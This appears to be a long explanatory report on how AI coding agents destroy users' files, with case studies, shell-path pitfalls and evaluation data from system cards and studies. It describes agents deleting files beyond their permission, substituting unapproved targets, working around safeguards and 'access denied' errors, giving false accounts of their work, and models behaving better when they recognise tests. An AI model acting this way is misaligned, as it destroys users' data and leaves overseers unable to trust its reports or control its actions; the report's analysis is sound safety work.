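A user or agent who knows the shell can read a saved script to see which addresses it contacts, which files it deletes, whether it edits a startup file and where it calls `sudo`. A careful reader might have spotted the line that sent Codecov customers' credentials to an unfamiliar server. But reading the script does not show what is in the program it downloads.

Legitimate and malicious installers also use many of the same commands. Guo and colleagues describe a gap between what code can do and what its author intends, because the same JavaScript function can start a build or give an attacker remote control of the machine. Similarly, an ordinary install script and one that installs a password stealer both download a program and run it, and the only visible difference may be the download address.

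Some tools use a language model to review install scripts. docs.rs' *scurl 0.3.4* documents one that downloads a script, searches it for 22 dangerous patterns, asks a model for a risk rating and then offers to run the saved copy. The tool also looks for text meant to manipulate the model, such as a fake line declaring the script safe, and refuses to run a script automatically if it finds any. In the manual's sample report, a script gets a low risk rating and credit for downloading from GitHub and verifying a checksum, although the tool has not examined what the script downloads. The manual calls the analysis "helpful but not infallible" and gives no detection rate.

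The closest measurements are for npm packages rather than shell scripts. Guo and colleagues ran 11 detection tools on their 6,420 malicious releases and on 7,288 popular harmless packages. Two of the tools, SocketAI and IntelGuard, used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini, but SocketAI caught 44% of the malicious releases and IntelGuard caught 94%. SocketAI instructs the model to challenge its earlier findings, which turned many correct detections into misses, and it reads at most 20 files per package. IntelGuard first retrieves similar examples of known malware for the model to compare. GuardDog, which applies fixed rules without a language model, caught 90% and took about 2.5 seconds per package, compared with 146 seconds for SocketAI.

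GPT-4.1 mini is a small model from 2025, and current models probably read code better. But 80% of the malicious releases contained nothing meant to evade detection. On average, the tools caught only 53% of the releases that actively resisted analysis.

IntelGuard also flagged 108 of the harmless packages, or 1.5%. If one install script in 1,000 were malicious, a reviewer with IntelGuard's rates would raise about 16 alarms per 1,000 scripts, 15 of them false. A clean result would be more informative, since only about one in 16,000 of the scripts that passed would be malicious. That figure assumes attackers do not adapt, but an attacker who can run the same reviewer can keep rewriting the script until it passes.

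## How an agent destroys files by mistake

A genuine, correctly signed coding agent can still delete the wrong files. The accidents described here involved no attacker. The users asked for ordinary work, such as tidying a project or making a backup, and the agent ran a command that did something else.

Most of these accounts come from the people who lost the files. OpenAI investigated the Codex deletions of July 2026 and published a cause, but the other explanations rest on users' posts and news coverage of those posts. Several posts also quote the model's own explanation. A model can accurately report which command ran by reading a log, but its account of why it chose that command is generated afterward and is much weaker evidence.

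### A home directory in the list of folders to delete

In December 2025, a Reddit user asked Claude Code to clean up the packages in an old repository. According to the user's post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, the agent destroyed a great deal of work. Claude then examined the user's log and found this command, which Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, also quoted on his blog:

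`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

After `rm -rf`, which deletes folders without asking, come four targets. The shell processes them before `rm` starts:

1. It splits the line into words at the spaces.
2. It finds the word that begins with an unquoted `~` and puts the path of the home directory in place of that character. On Alice's Mac, `~/` becomes `/Users/alice/`.
3. It starts `rm` with the finished list: `tests/`, `patches/`, `plan/` and `/Users/alice/`.
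4. `rm` looks for the first three in the current folder and deletes them, then deletes the home directory.

The shell replaces the tilde with the path to the home directory before `rm` runs. Common versions of `rm` refuse to delete the root folder, `/`, which contains the whole system, but treat a home directory like any other folder. Claude's reply listed what the command would delete, including the user's desktop, documents, downloads, stored passwords and application data.

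If the user posted the log's contents accurately, the command explains the loss, but not why the model added `~/`. Claude said only that the addition was accidental. The project may have contained a folder literally named `~`. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, describes such a case from November 28, 2025. Claude Code had created a folder with that name by mistake, and when it later tried to remove the folder with `rm -rf ~`, the shell replaced the tilde with the path of the user's home directory.

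People make this mistake too. The blog post *rm rf home* describes a programmer who put `~/backups` in quotation marks in a backup script. Quotation marks stop the shell from expanding a tilde, so the script created a folder named `~`. The programmer noticed the folder, typed `rm -rf ~` out of habit and deleted the home directory, including the keys for logging in to the server. The programmer had just enough time to make new keys in a session that was still open.

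Small differences in writing a path therefore matter a great deal:

| Written in the command | What `rm` receives on Alice's Mac |
|---|---|
| `~` | `/Users/alice`, her home directory |
| `"~"` | `~`, a folder of that name inside the current folder |
| `./~` | `./~`, the same folder |
| `"$HOME"` | `/Users/alice`, her home directory |
| `'$HOME'` | `$HOME`, a folder of that name inside the current folder |

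A stray space can do the same damage. `rm -rf ~/old` deletes one folder, while `rm -rf ~/ old` deletes the home directory and then tries to delete a folder called `old`. Double quotation marks would prevent the tilde errors, but the shell still fills in variables such as `$HOME` inside them.

### A temporary folder named `$HOME`

In July 2026, developers reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, was deleting their files and data. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Matt Shumer, who runs OthersideAI, lost nearly every file on his Mac during a clean-up task. Another developer, Bruno Lemos, lost the production database that his live service depended on.

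Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's work on Codex, looked into what he called a handful of reports of deleted files. According to his explanation, reproduced in Willison (2026), the deletions most commonly happened in full-access mode, with both the sandbox and the automatic reviewer off. The model tried to point `$HOME` to a temporary folder, then made "an honest mistake" and deleted `$HOME` itself.

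`HOME` is an environment variable that holds the path of the user's home directory, and many programs consult it to find their settings. Changing it can be sensible. A programmer who wants to test a program without disturbing the real settings can point `HOME` to an empty folder, run the test and delete the folder afterwards:

```
export HOME=/tmp/test-home
mkdir -p "$HOME"
npm test
rm -rf "$HOME"
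```

The last line deletes only `/tmp/test-home` if the same shell runs all four lines, but it deletes the user's real home directory if a different shell runs it.

Sottiaux did not explain why the variable had its original value when the deletion ran. One ordinary cause is a harness that runs each command in a separate process, as Claude Code does. A model can change `HOME` in one tool call and delete `"$HOME"` in the next, when the variable has its real value again.

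The change may also have applied to only one command. `HOME=/tmp/test-home npm test` changes the variable only for `npm test`, so a later `rm -rf "$HOME"` deletes the real home directory. Even `HOME=/tmp/test-home rm -rf "$HOME"` deletes the real directory, because the shell substitutes the current value of `$HOME` before it applies the new one.

The mistake would have done much less damage if the model had used a new variable name, such as `scratch`. If the setting got lost between commands, `scratch` would be empty, and `rm -rf "$scratch"` would delete nothing. An empty variable is still dangerous in a longer path, because `rm -rf "$scratch"/*` becomes `rm -rf /*`, which tries to delete every top-level folder on the computer. Careful script writers use `${scratch:?}`, which makes the shell stop with an error if the variable is empty.

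OpenAI's account is the best-supported explanation for these cases because the company investigated several reports together, but it does not cover all of them. Vaughan reports that Lemos lost his production database after the model ran "destructive integration tests" unprompted, and deleting a home directory would not normally destroy a production database. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* cautioned that no one had confirmed that a single flaw was behind the reports.

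In July, OpenAI began revising the developer message, which gives the model its standing instructions, and steering users toward safer permission settings, according to Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files*. Vaughan adds that a Codex update on July 16 recognised more ways of writing a forced `rm`. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that Sottiaux accepted that the deletions should not happen even in full-access mode, though he described them as extremely rare.

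OpenAI made more changes in August. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that Codex now checks the target of a deletion command before running it, and that OpenAI blocked a way of entering full-access mode by accident. Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* lists additional training against destructive actions and an instruction not to reuse system variables such as `$HOME`.

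The instruction about variables deals with this particular mistake. A check that works out the target's final path may be more useful, because it could also catch a home directory that the model wrote as `~/` or in full.

### Files moved into a folder that was never created

In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the cybersecurity company Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal. Slashdot reports that he asked it to move the files from his coding experiments with Claude into a new folder named "anuraag_xyz project". Afterwards, he could not find the folder. According to *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database, the command to create the folder had failed, but Gemini carried on as if it existed, and its move commands overwrote all but one of the files.

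A move command can destroy files because its effect depends on what already exists at the destination. On macOS and Linux, `mv notes.txt new` puts the file into `new` if a folder of that name exists. If nothing has that name, the command renames the file to `new`. If a file called `new` already exists, the command normally replaces it without asking.

Suppose a folder contains `notes.txt`, `app.py` and `data.csv`, and an agent wants to move them into a new folder next to it:

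| Command | What the agent expects | What happens on the disk |
|---|---|---|
| `mkdir ../new` | An empty folder named `new` | The command fails, and there is no folder |
| `mv notes.txt ../new` | One file in the folder | `notes.txt` becomes a file named `new` |
| `mv app.py ../new` | Two files in the folder | `app.py` replaces that file, and the notes are gone |
| `mv data.csv ../new` | Three files in the folder | `data.csv` replaces it in turn, and the program is gone |

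The only file left is named `new`, with no extension, and has the contents of `data.csv`. All three `mv` commands finish without an error, so only the result of `mkdir` could have alerted the agent. A slash at the end of the destination would have prevented the loss, because `mv notes.txt ../new/` fails and leaves the file where it was if `../new` is not a folder.

Gemini gave much the same explanation, writing that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that it had misread the moves as successful. The word "likely" suggests that Gemini had not confirmed the cause. A commenter quoted this passage in the online discussion of *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, which Gupta posted as anuraag2601.

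There is also some reason to doubt that the files overwrote one another exactly as in the example, although Gupta's loss itself is better established. Gupta's log came from PowerShell, whose move command does not replace an existing file unless the user forces it. The older Windows `move` command usually prompts for confirmation before replacing a file, except in a batch script. The Incident Database's summary does not identify the command that Gemini used, and it calls the log "purported".

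Renaming can destroy files in the same way. A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported in *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)* that the agent had written a renaming script for bash that ran in zsh instead. In bash, a successful pattern match stores the matching text in a variable that zsh leaves empty by default. A script that builds new names from that variable can give every file the same name, so each renamed file replaces the one before. The user complained that the agent had not checked for duplicate names first or counted the files afterwards.

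Agents can also empty files while editing them. In *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes a command that was supposed to read each file, change the text and write it back. The command opened each file for writing before reading it, which in Python erases the contents, so it had no text to change and saved an empty file.

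About 54 files lost their contents, and many were left with only a single line break. The agent had reported a successful build, but that build ran before the edit, so it did not show that the files were intact. The user restored the project from Git but lost any uncommitted changes.

### Links that lead to live data

A link is an entry in a folder that points to a file or folder stored elsewhere. Windows has a type called a junction, which makes a folder appear in a second place without copying it. Suppose `C:\test\data` is a junction to `C:\project\data`. A test program that opens `C:\test\data\prices.csv` reads the project's real prices. There is only one copy of the file, so deleting it through the test folder also deletes it from the project.

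SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an accident reported in September 2026. A developer had asked an agent to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* identifies the agent as Claude Code. The agent completed most of the work, but one job was to rebuild a testing environment that contained junctions.

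In terms of the example, the deletion would have gone like this:

1. A command starts deleting everything in `C:\test`.
2. It comes to `data`. A program that recognises junctions would remove the link here and leave the project alone.
3. This program treats `data` as an ordinary folder and opens it.
4. It deletes `prices.csv` and everything else it finds there, all of which belongs to the live project.

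The developer lost about 48,000 files in 103 seconds. The deletion also damaged the Git database that stored the project's history, so the developer could not recover older versions from it. Reddit users criticised the developer for having no remote backup.

The explanation of the cause comes from the developer's account, which SC Media UK got through TechRadar, and TechRadar's headline includes the word "allegedly". SC Media UK writes that the agent failed to recognise the junctions. The model may not have checked for links, or it may have detected them and still used a deletion command that follows them. Either way, a person reading a command to delete `C:\test` would have no reason to expect damage to `C:\project`.

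Links on macOS and Linux carry a similar risk, although `rm -r` is safer by default. If `data` is a link, `rm -r data` removes only the link. But `rm -rf data/*` deletes the original files, because the shell first follows the link to list what is inside.

### Clean-ups and safety tests that delete files

Some accidents happen after the agent has finished the main task, or while it is trying to make a task safer. In August 2026, two users reported that Claude had deleted their home directories in these situations.

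The first user had asked Claude Opus 5 for a backup. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, a Tom's Hardware article that relies on the user's Reddit post, reports that the model decided it had put the backup in the wrong place and tried to remove it. It replied "Sorry, typo" after running `rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"`, which deleted the user's real files.

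The computer ran Windows, but the agent was using a Unix-style shell, which writes `C:\Users\harih` as `/c/Users/harih`. Tom's Hardware suggests that the model did not match the unfamiliar form to the user's real folder. KOCPC, a technology site, suggests that the model treated the folder as temporary.

A difference in how Python and the shell interpret paths could also explain the deletion. On Windows, a Python script treats `/c/Users/harih` as `C:\c\Users\harih`, while the shell treats it as `C:\Users\harih`. If a script created the first folder by mistake and the model then tried to delete it from the shell using the same path, it would delete the real user folder. This is a guess, and the press explanations are also reconstructions.

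The command covered only the user's profile folder, not the "entire drive" as the user wrote. KOCPC points out that Windows survived, so the computer could still start. But the loss was serious, because the profile folder holds the documents, pictures, browser data and source code that a user cannot reinstall.

Sebastien Guillemot, a developer, lost his home directory to a test of a safety feature. Guillemot (2026), in *Bad news*, describes what led up to it:

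1. His agents kept filling `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files. He asked Claude Fable to give each agent its own part of `/tmp`, which the system would later delete.
2. Fable warned that an agent might still be using its files, and wrote a script to detect active agents. Guillemot thought the script too complicated.
3. Fable then began a critical review of its own design, which he had not requested. During the review, Anthropic's safety classifier twice moved the work to another model, first Opus 5 and then Opus 4.8.
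4. Opus 4.8 noticed that a link inside `/tmp` could lead a clean-up to delete files elsewhere. To prevent this, it wrote a deletion script that was supposed to work only inside `/tmp`.
5. To show that the script would refuse any other target, it told the script to delete the home directory. The script did not refuse.

Opus 4.8 correctly identified the danger of links, but caused a larger loss while guarding against it. Guillemot found that the script had left `/tmp` intact, so the junk he wanted to remove was still there.

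Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* blames a collision between variables. Daily News' *Claude Downgrade Bug Deletes Developer's 700GB Home Directory* explains that the test and the clean-up used the same variable name. In outline, such an error looks like this:

```
target="$HOME"       # test: the script should refuse this
# ...
rm -rf "$target"     # clean-up: meant for a folder in /tmp
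```

If the error took this form, the script's path check may have worked while the commands around it deleted the files. A better test would have used a folder with a few worthless files and a rule that the script must not touch it. If the safeguard had failed, the test would have revealed the fault without destroying anything of value.

The switch to an older model may have contributed, as Tom's Hardware suggests, but nobody has shown that Fable would have tested the script differently, and the newer Opus 5 had deleted another user's home directory earlier that month.

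Other clean-ups went wrong because the agent misjudged what the user still needed. Joey Kudish, one of the developers who complained about GPT-5.6 Sol, said in a post on X reported by eWeek that the model finished his task correctly and then, while cleaning up, deleted files it should have left alone. Vaughan describes a case from April 2026 in which a Codex user was having a project rewritten from Python to Go. The agent concluded that the rewrite was complete enough to tidy up and deleted the entire project, using a command that an automatic reviewer had approved.

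In that case, the path was apparently correct and the command worked as intended. The agent was wrong about whether the work was finished, and checking the path would not have revealed that mistake.

### Speed, permanent deletion and unchecked assumptions

The junction accident destroyed about 466 files per second. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* reports that an agent in Cursor took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, a startup. `rm` is just as fast when a person types it, but a person normally sees the command before pressing Enter. Someone who has left an agent working unattended may learn of the command only from its effects.

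In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reports asking Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project. The agent instead began deleting files across the C: drive. The user noticed only when error messages appeared for files that the agent lacked permission to delete. In total, according to the user, 700 GB were lost.

Deleting a file on the desktop normally moves it to the Trash or Recycle Bin, where the user can retrieve it. `rm` skips that step, removing the file's entry and letting the system reuse the space. Docker recounts that in early 2026 the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, to organise his wife's desktop. He had given it permission to delete only temporary Office files, but it used terminal commands to delete a folder of family photos covering 15 years, with at least 15,000 files.

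Overwriting a file is no safer than deleting it, because the old contents do not go to the Trash either. Recovery software can sometimes find pieces of a deleted file until the system reuses the space. Guillemot got much of his work back partly this way, but he also had copies on GitHub and fragments in several other places.

Agents make these mistakes partly because a model can't continuously see the disk. It has only the text in its input: the user's request, the files it has read and the output of earlier commands. It has to infer the rest, and its inferences can be out of date or wrong from the start. In the three-file example, the model's assumption about the disk is wrong from the first command, and each successful move seems to confirm it.

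A brief check would have exposed many of these errors. Putting `echo` in front of a deletion command makes the shell print the expanded line without running it, so `echo rm -rf "$HOME"` shows the folder that the real command would delete. Listing the destination after `mkdir` would show whether the folder exists. On Windows, an agent can list the junctions in a folder before deleting it.

However, the agent has to check the path under the same conditions in which it will delete it. If an agent sets `$HOME` to a temporary folder, prints it in that shell, and then deletes `"$HOME"` from a new shell, it sees the temporary folder but deletes the real home folder. Checking and deleting the path in a single script is safer.

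Agents can run such checks, and often do look at files before changing them. But a model that assumes a folder exists or a variable has a certain value has no particular reason to check. The reports have continued with newer models. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* (lasertiger), a Codex user running GPT-6 Sol on a cloud server describes damage to systemd, the program that starts and manages services on many Linux systems, and puts the cost at more than $10,000.

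## How often agents damage files, and how badly

Accounts of single accidents show how an agent can destroy files, but not how often this happens or which failures cause most of the losses. Zhong and colleagues studied the causes by collecting hundreds of public complaints. Some of the most detailed figures on frequency come from OpenAI's tests of its own models, but they are better for comparing models than for predicting what ordinary users will experience.

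### What 290 public reports describe

Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) were GitHub issues, the bug reports and complaints filed on a project's public page. The others came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database (11), a US government catalogue of software flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and any case where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

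Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports, Codex for 61, Cursor for 37, Gemini for 32 and Copilot for 28. The remaining 35 involve eight other harnesses. A product with more users or a busier issue tracker will get more complaints, so these counts don't show which products are safer.

The researchers counted 158 incidents with confirmed harm to real users, a little over half of the collection. The other reports cover 49 exploits, in which someone demonstrated a working attack, and 83 weaknesses, which are flaws that nobody had shown to cause harm.

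The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand and settled on a set of categories. An agent then labelled all 290. The researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed the other 190 by hand, and adjusted the definitions as they went. They saw the agent's labels for those 190 before choosing their own, which may have influenced some close calls.

They assessed the consequences only for the 207 incidents and exploits:

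| Question | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote to files harmfully, mostly by overwriting them: 44%. Deleted files: 39%. Leaked secrets: 17%. |
| Was the harm outside the project? | Yes: 42%, made up of system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) and secrets (13%). |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened: 68%. Recognised the harm and apologised: 21%. Gave a false account: 11%. |
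| When did the user notice? | At once: 83%. Later: 10%. Never: 8%. |
| Could the user recover? | Easily: 31%. With considerable effort: 29%. Only in part: 17%. Not at all: 23%. |

Each percentage leaves out reports that were silent on that question, so the rows do not all cover the same number of cases.

Harmful writes were slightly more common than deletions, although deleted home directories get more press coverage. Agents replaced source files with placeholder text, emptied files, or overwrote real data with invented data. These losses are easier to miss because the file is still there under its usual name.

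Agents often have legitimate reasons to access files outside the project, since package managers, for example, write to shared folders. In one report, an agent installing an add-on corrupted the harness's settings file and then deleted it, along with the user's server configurations and access tokens. Still, more than half of the harm was inside the project, where a coding agent has to be able to write.

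The 68% figure means that an agent's closing message is poor evidence that the files are intact. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file.

These reports probably understate how often users fail to notice damage, because someone who never notices a damaged file never posts about it. The 8% of cases in which the victim was unaware come from security researchers, who mostly describe silent theft of credentials. Permanent losses make up 40% of these reports but probably a smaller share of all accidents, because a user who restores a file with one Git command has little reason to write a complaint.

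### Model, harness and user as causes

For the causes, Zhong and colleagues used all 290 reports and assigned each to one or more of three roles:

| Role | Reports | Failures within that role |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 218 | Protections that failed (147); fixed rules that did not suit the task (130) |
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130); instructions not followed (56); prompt injection (21) |
| User | 105 | Approved everything in advance (80); approved a prompt that did not reveal the command's effect (31) |

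The categories overlap, and the three totals add up to 491, or about 1.7 roles per report. A single accident counts three times if the model writes a bad deletion command, the harness's filter lets it through, and the user has switched off approval prompts.

The harness has the highest count in the table, but it usually contributes by failing to stop the model's action rather than by starting the accident. The total also includes the 83 weaknesses, many of which are presumably harness flaws reported to the maker before they caused any harm. Counting only confirmed incidents might give the model a larger share.

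When the model took a wrong action, it pursued the wrong goal in 76 reports, went beyond the scope of the task in 50, and used a tool incorrectly in only 27. The last group includes the unescaped tildes and misplaced quotation marks that wipe home directories. More often, the command worked as intended but wasn't what the user had asked for. Agents deleted files that the user had asked them to archive or rename. One that was supposed to delete only the files it had created deleted all the project's code.

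Written instructions gave limited protection. In 38 reports, the model failed to follow an instruction that was still in its input. In 28, the instruction was no longer there, because a harness summarizes the earlier conversation when a session grows too long, and the summary can omit a rule such as "always quote paths". A model that follows instructions more reliably would not fix this second problem, because the rule would still be missing from its input.

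The largest group of failed harness protections (77 reports) involves the gap between built-in file tools and the shell. Filters based on a command's text are involved in 52 reports, and sandboxes that were too strict or too loose in 41.

### Why the reports cannot give a rate

Public reports don't give the total number of agent sessions or the number that damaged files, so they can't be used to calculate how likely a session is to cause damage.

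Suppose people ran a billion agent sessions during the study period. The 158 confirmed incidents would then be one in about 6.3 million sessions. But if only one in 1,000 people harmed posted about it where the researchers looked, the true rate would be one in about 6,300. Both the billion and the one in 1,000 are invented, and the 290 reports can't be used to check either.

Developers are probably also more likely to post about losing 15 years of family photos than about losing ten minutes of work, which they can just redo. Users of Claude Code and Codex have an obvious place to report accidents on GitHub, but reports about less open products may end up in private support tickets.

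The companies that run the models have much better data. OpenAI's head of Codex called the July 2026 deletions extremely rare. He may well be right, but he gave no count that an outsider could check.

### OpenAI's test of overwriting

OpenAI has measured one kind of damage under controlled conditions. When it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it said that its Codex models had been more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. For example, a user might correct a line in a file while the agent is working on the same project. The agent might then treat the change as a mistake and run `git reset --hard`, which returns the files to their last committed version and discards the user's correction.

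OpenAI addressed this when training GPT-5.3-Codex with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. A second model played the user and made conflicting edits, and GPT-5.3-Codex earned a reward if it did not undo them. OpenAI also added instructions in Codex for the model to ask the user about such conflicts before going on.

The company built an evaluation to see whether this worked. It gives the model a task in a workspace that contains a user's changes and data, placed deliberately so that the model may be tempted to overwrite them. One score records how well the model leaves that material alone. A stricter one requires the model to leave it alone and also complete the task correctly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of three models, contains these results:

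| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and finished correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (the largest of the three) | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (the smallest) | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If the scores are shares of test runs, Sol overwrote protected material in 17 runs out of 100, compared with 12 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI accurately described Sol's result as slightly lower on avoidance and equal on the combined measure. The combined scores are equal despite Sol's extra overwriting because Sol finished correctly in about 53% of the runs where it avoided overwriting, against 50% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave no margin of error, so the five-point difference in overwriting could partly be noise.

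The two models were also tested under different conditions. OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with additional cautionary prompts, but it tried to train GPT-5.6 to be cautious without them so that the model could work more independently. After Sol began deleting users' files that same month, OpenAI revised the model's standing instructions again. This does not prove that the missing prompts caused the deletions. The test would have been a poor predictor of them anyway, since a model can respect a user's edits and still mistake the home directory for a temporary folder.

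The scores also don't measure how often a model overwrites files in normal use, because OpenAI planted an obstacle in every task and most real tasks have none.

### Severity-3 actions in simulated work

The same system card describes a test that comes closer to everyday use. OpenAI took records of its own employees working with coding agents and replayed them:

1. It cut off a real conversation before the agent's last turn.
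2. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each wrote a new version of that turn, including any tool calls.
3. Another model simulated the results of the tool calls, with access to a copy of the project's code, so a destructive command could not destroy anything real.
4. A monitoring model read the turn, along with the agent's written reasoning, and rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include deleting cloud data without asking, disabling monitoring, disguising actions to get around security controls, and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. Severity 4 is for actions that are part of a wider harmful plan, and Sol produced none.

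In simulation, Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored employees' real use of the model, which makes it less likely that the simulation alone produced the result. OpenAI suspects the cause is Sol's greater persistence, especially at the highest reasoning settings, which its staff use widely. Instructions that stressed persistence could make the problem worse. OpenAI called the absolute rates low but advised people to supervise the model when it works as a coding agent, particularly on long tasks.

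This persistence can destroy work. In one case from the internal monitoring, a user had authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server). Sol could not find them where it looked, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved changes on one machine might be gone.

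The damage came from the substitution. The user had approved a deletion, so the model might have treated a question such as "may I delete these machines?" as redundant.

### Whether newer models are safer

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* repeated the replay test with 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, while GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 on the same tasks. OpenAI later added results for GPT-6 Sol, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, from a slightly smaller set of tasks.

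| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 3 or above, 54,218 tasks | 73 (0.135%) | Not in this comparison | 34 (0.063%) |
| Severity 3 or above, 50,319 tasks | 66 (0.131%) | 42 (0.083%) | Not in this comparison |

The gap between Astra and the older Sol is too large to plausibly be due to chance in sampling. The improvement in GPT-6 Sol is smaller and is based on a difference of 24 flags.

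For a developer who makes 5,000 requests a year (20 on each of 250 working days), these rates would mean about seven severity-3 flags a year with GPT-5.6 Sol and about three with Astra. These figures are only illustrative. OpenAI warns that its employees' work differs from its customers', and a flag is a monitoring model's judgement. Many flags have nothing to do with lost files. In the four examples OpenAI published for Astra, the model used a secret key without permission, weakened a safeguard on software releases, bypassed an application's access controls, and gave an automated helper more permissions than it needed.

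A separate test in the same card measured how often the models took destructive actions in realistic versions of workplace applications, such as email and project management. OpenAI made mistakes more likely by including ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items. GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in none. When OpenAI added its standard written policy on when to ask for confirmation, Sol's rate also fell to zero. These results are for computer and browser use, not programming in a shell.

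Astra was also less likely than Sol to work around obstacles. In OpenAI's tests at the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around a warning or an "access denied" error in 64% of runs, and Astra did in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes. In coding tasks that OpenAI had chosen to provoke misleading statements, Astra made about a quarter as many about its work as Sol did. That could matter for file damage, since a false report delays the user's search for a backup.

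Some of this progress may be overstated, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI removed every task where either model had shown this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol, but this method misses cases where a model recognises the test without writing it down. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran its own tests and found signs of awareness in about half of Astra's runs at the highest setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

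GPT-5.6 Sol is also a fairly weak baseline, because it did worse than GPT-5.5 on severity-3 actions. Halving Sol's rate therefore does not establish that Astra is safer than GPT-5.5. The overwriting test might have helped to settle this, but OpenAI did not give it a separate section in the Astra card's safety and alignment evaluations.

The next model did not continue the improvement. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but withdrew it in late September because it did not stay within the scope of its tasks, according to *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026). *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) adds that the model acted without users' permission and misreported what it had done. The same faults cause agents to lose files during routine clean-ups. OpenAI's internal tests caught them before release. On November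 17, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers a new Astra and a new Sol.

Anthropic's models also appear to have improved, though there is less evidence for this. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the final version attempted something destructive in 0.3% of cases in one evaluation, and was less destructive than Claude Opus 4.6 in a test involving Claude Code. The 0.3% figure is not comparable with Astra's 0.063%, because the two companies used different tasks and definitions.

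According to the same analysis, people give more capable models longer tasks and wider access, so these models can fail less often and still do more damage when they fail.

On OpenAI's measures, newer models have not always been safer. They got somewhat worse between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and clearly better between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, but OpenAI judged a later model unfit to release.

### Documents that change a little with each edit

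Severity ratings and deletion counts cover actions that people would object to if they saw them. An agent can also damage a file while doing the job it was given, by altering something it should have left alone. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this across 52 kinds of professional documents, including accounts, recipes, subtitles, sheet music and Python programs.

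Checking thousands of edits for mistakes is hard, so the researchers used pairs of tasks in which the second edit reverses the first. In one pair, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into a single list in date order in a new session. The result should match the original document, so any difference is an error. The researchers chained ten of these round trips together, for a total of 20 edits, and compared the result with the original after each round trip.

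Each kind of document has its own scoring program. For a recipe, changing the order of the ingredients does not lower the score, but changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers it a lot. A score of 75 therefore does not mean that a quarter of the words are missing.

All 19 models lost content, and on average the score after 20 edits was about half of what it should have been. Five of them show the range:

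| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with at least one large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% |

Laban and colleagues found that large errors, meaning losses of at least ten points in a single round trip, account for about 80% of the total loss. The models often made several edits almost perfectly and then badly damaged the document in one, so a user who finds the first few edits clean has learned little about the later ones.

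Weaker models damaged files mostly by dropping content, while the strongest did so mostly by introducing errors into content they kept. A reader may notice a missing section but probably won't notice a wrong figure in a table that looks complete.

Damage was greater in longer documents. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Without unrelated files in the input, its final score rose from 71.5 to 77.8. Coding agents routinely work with long inputs full of material that turns out to be irrelevant.

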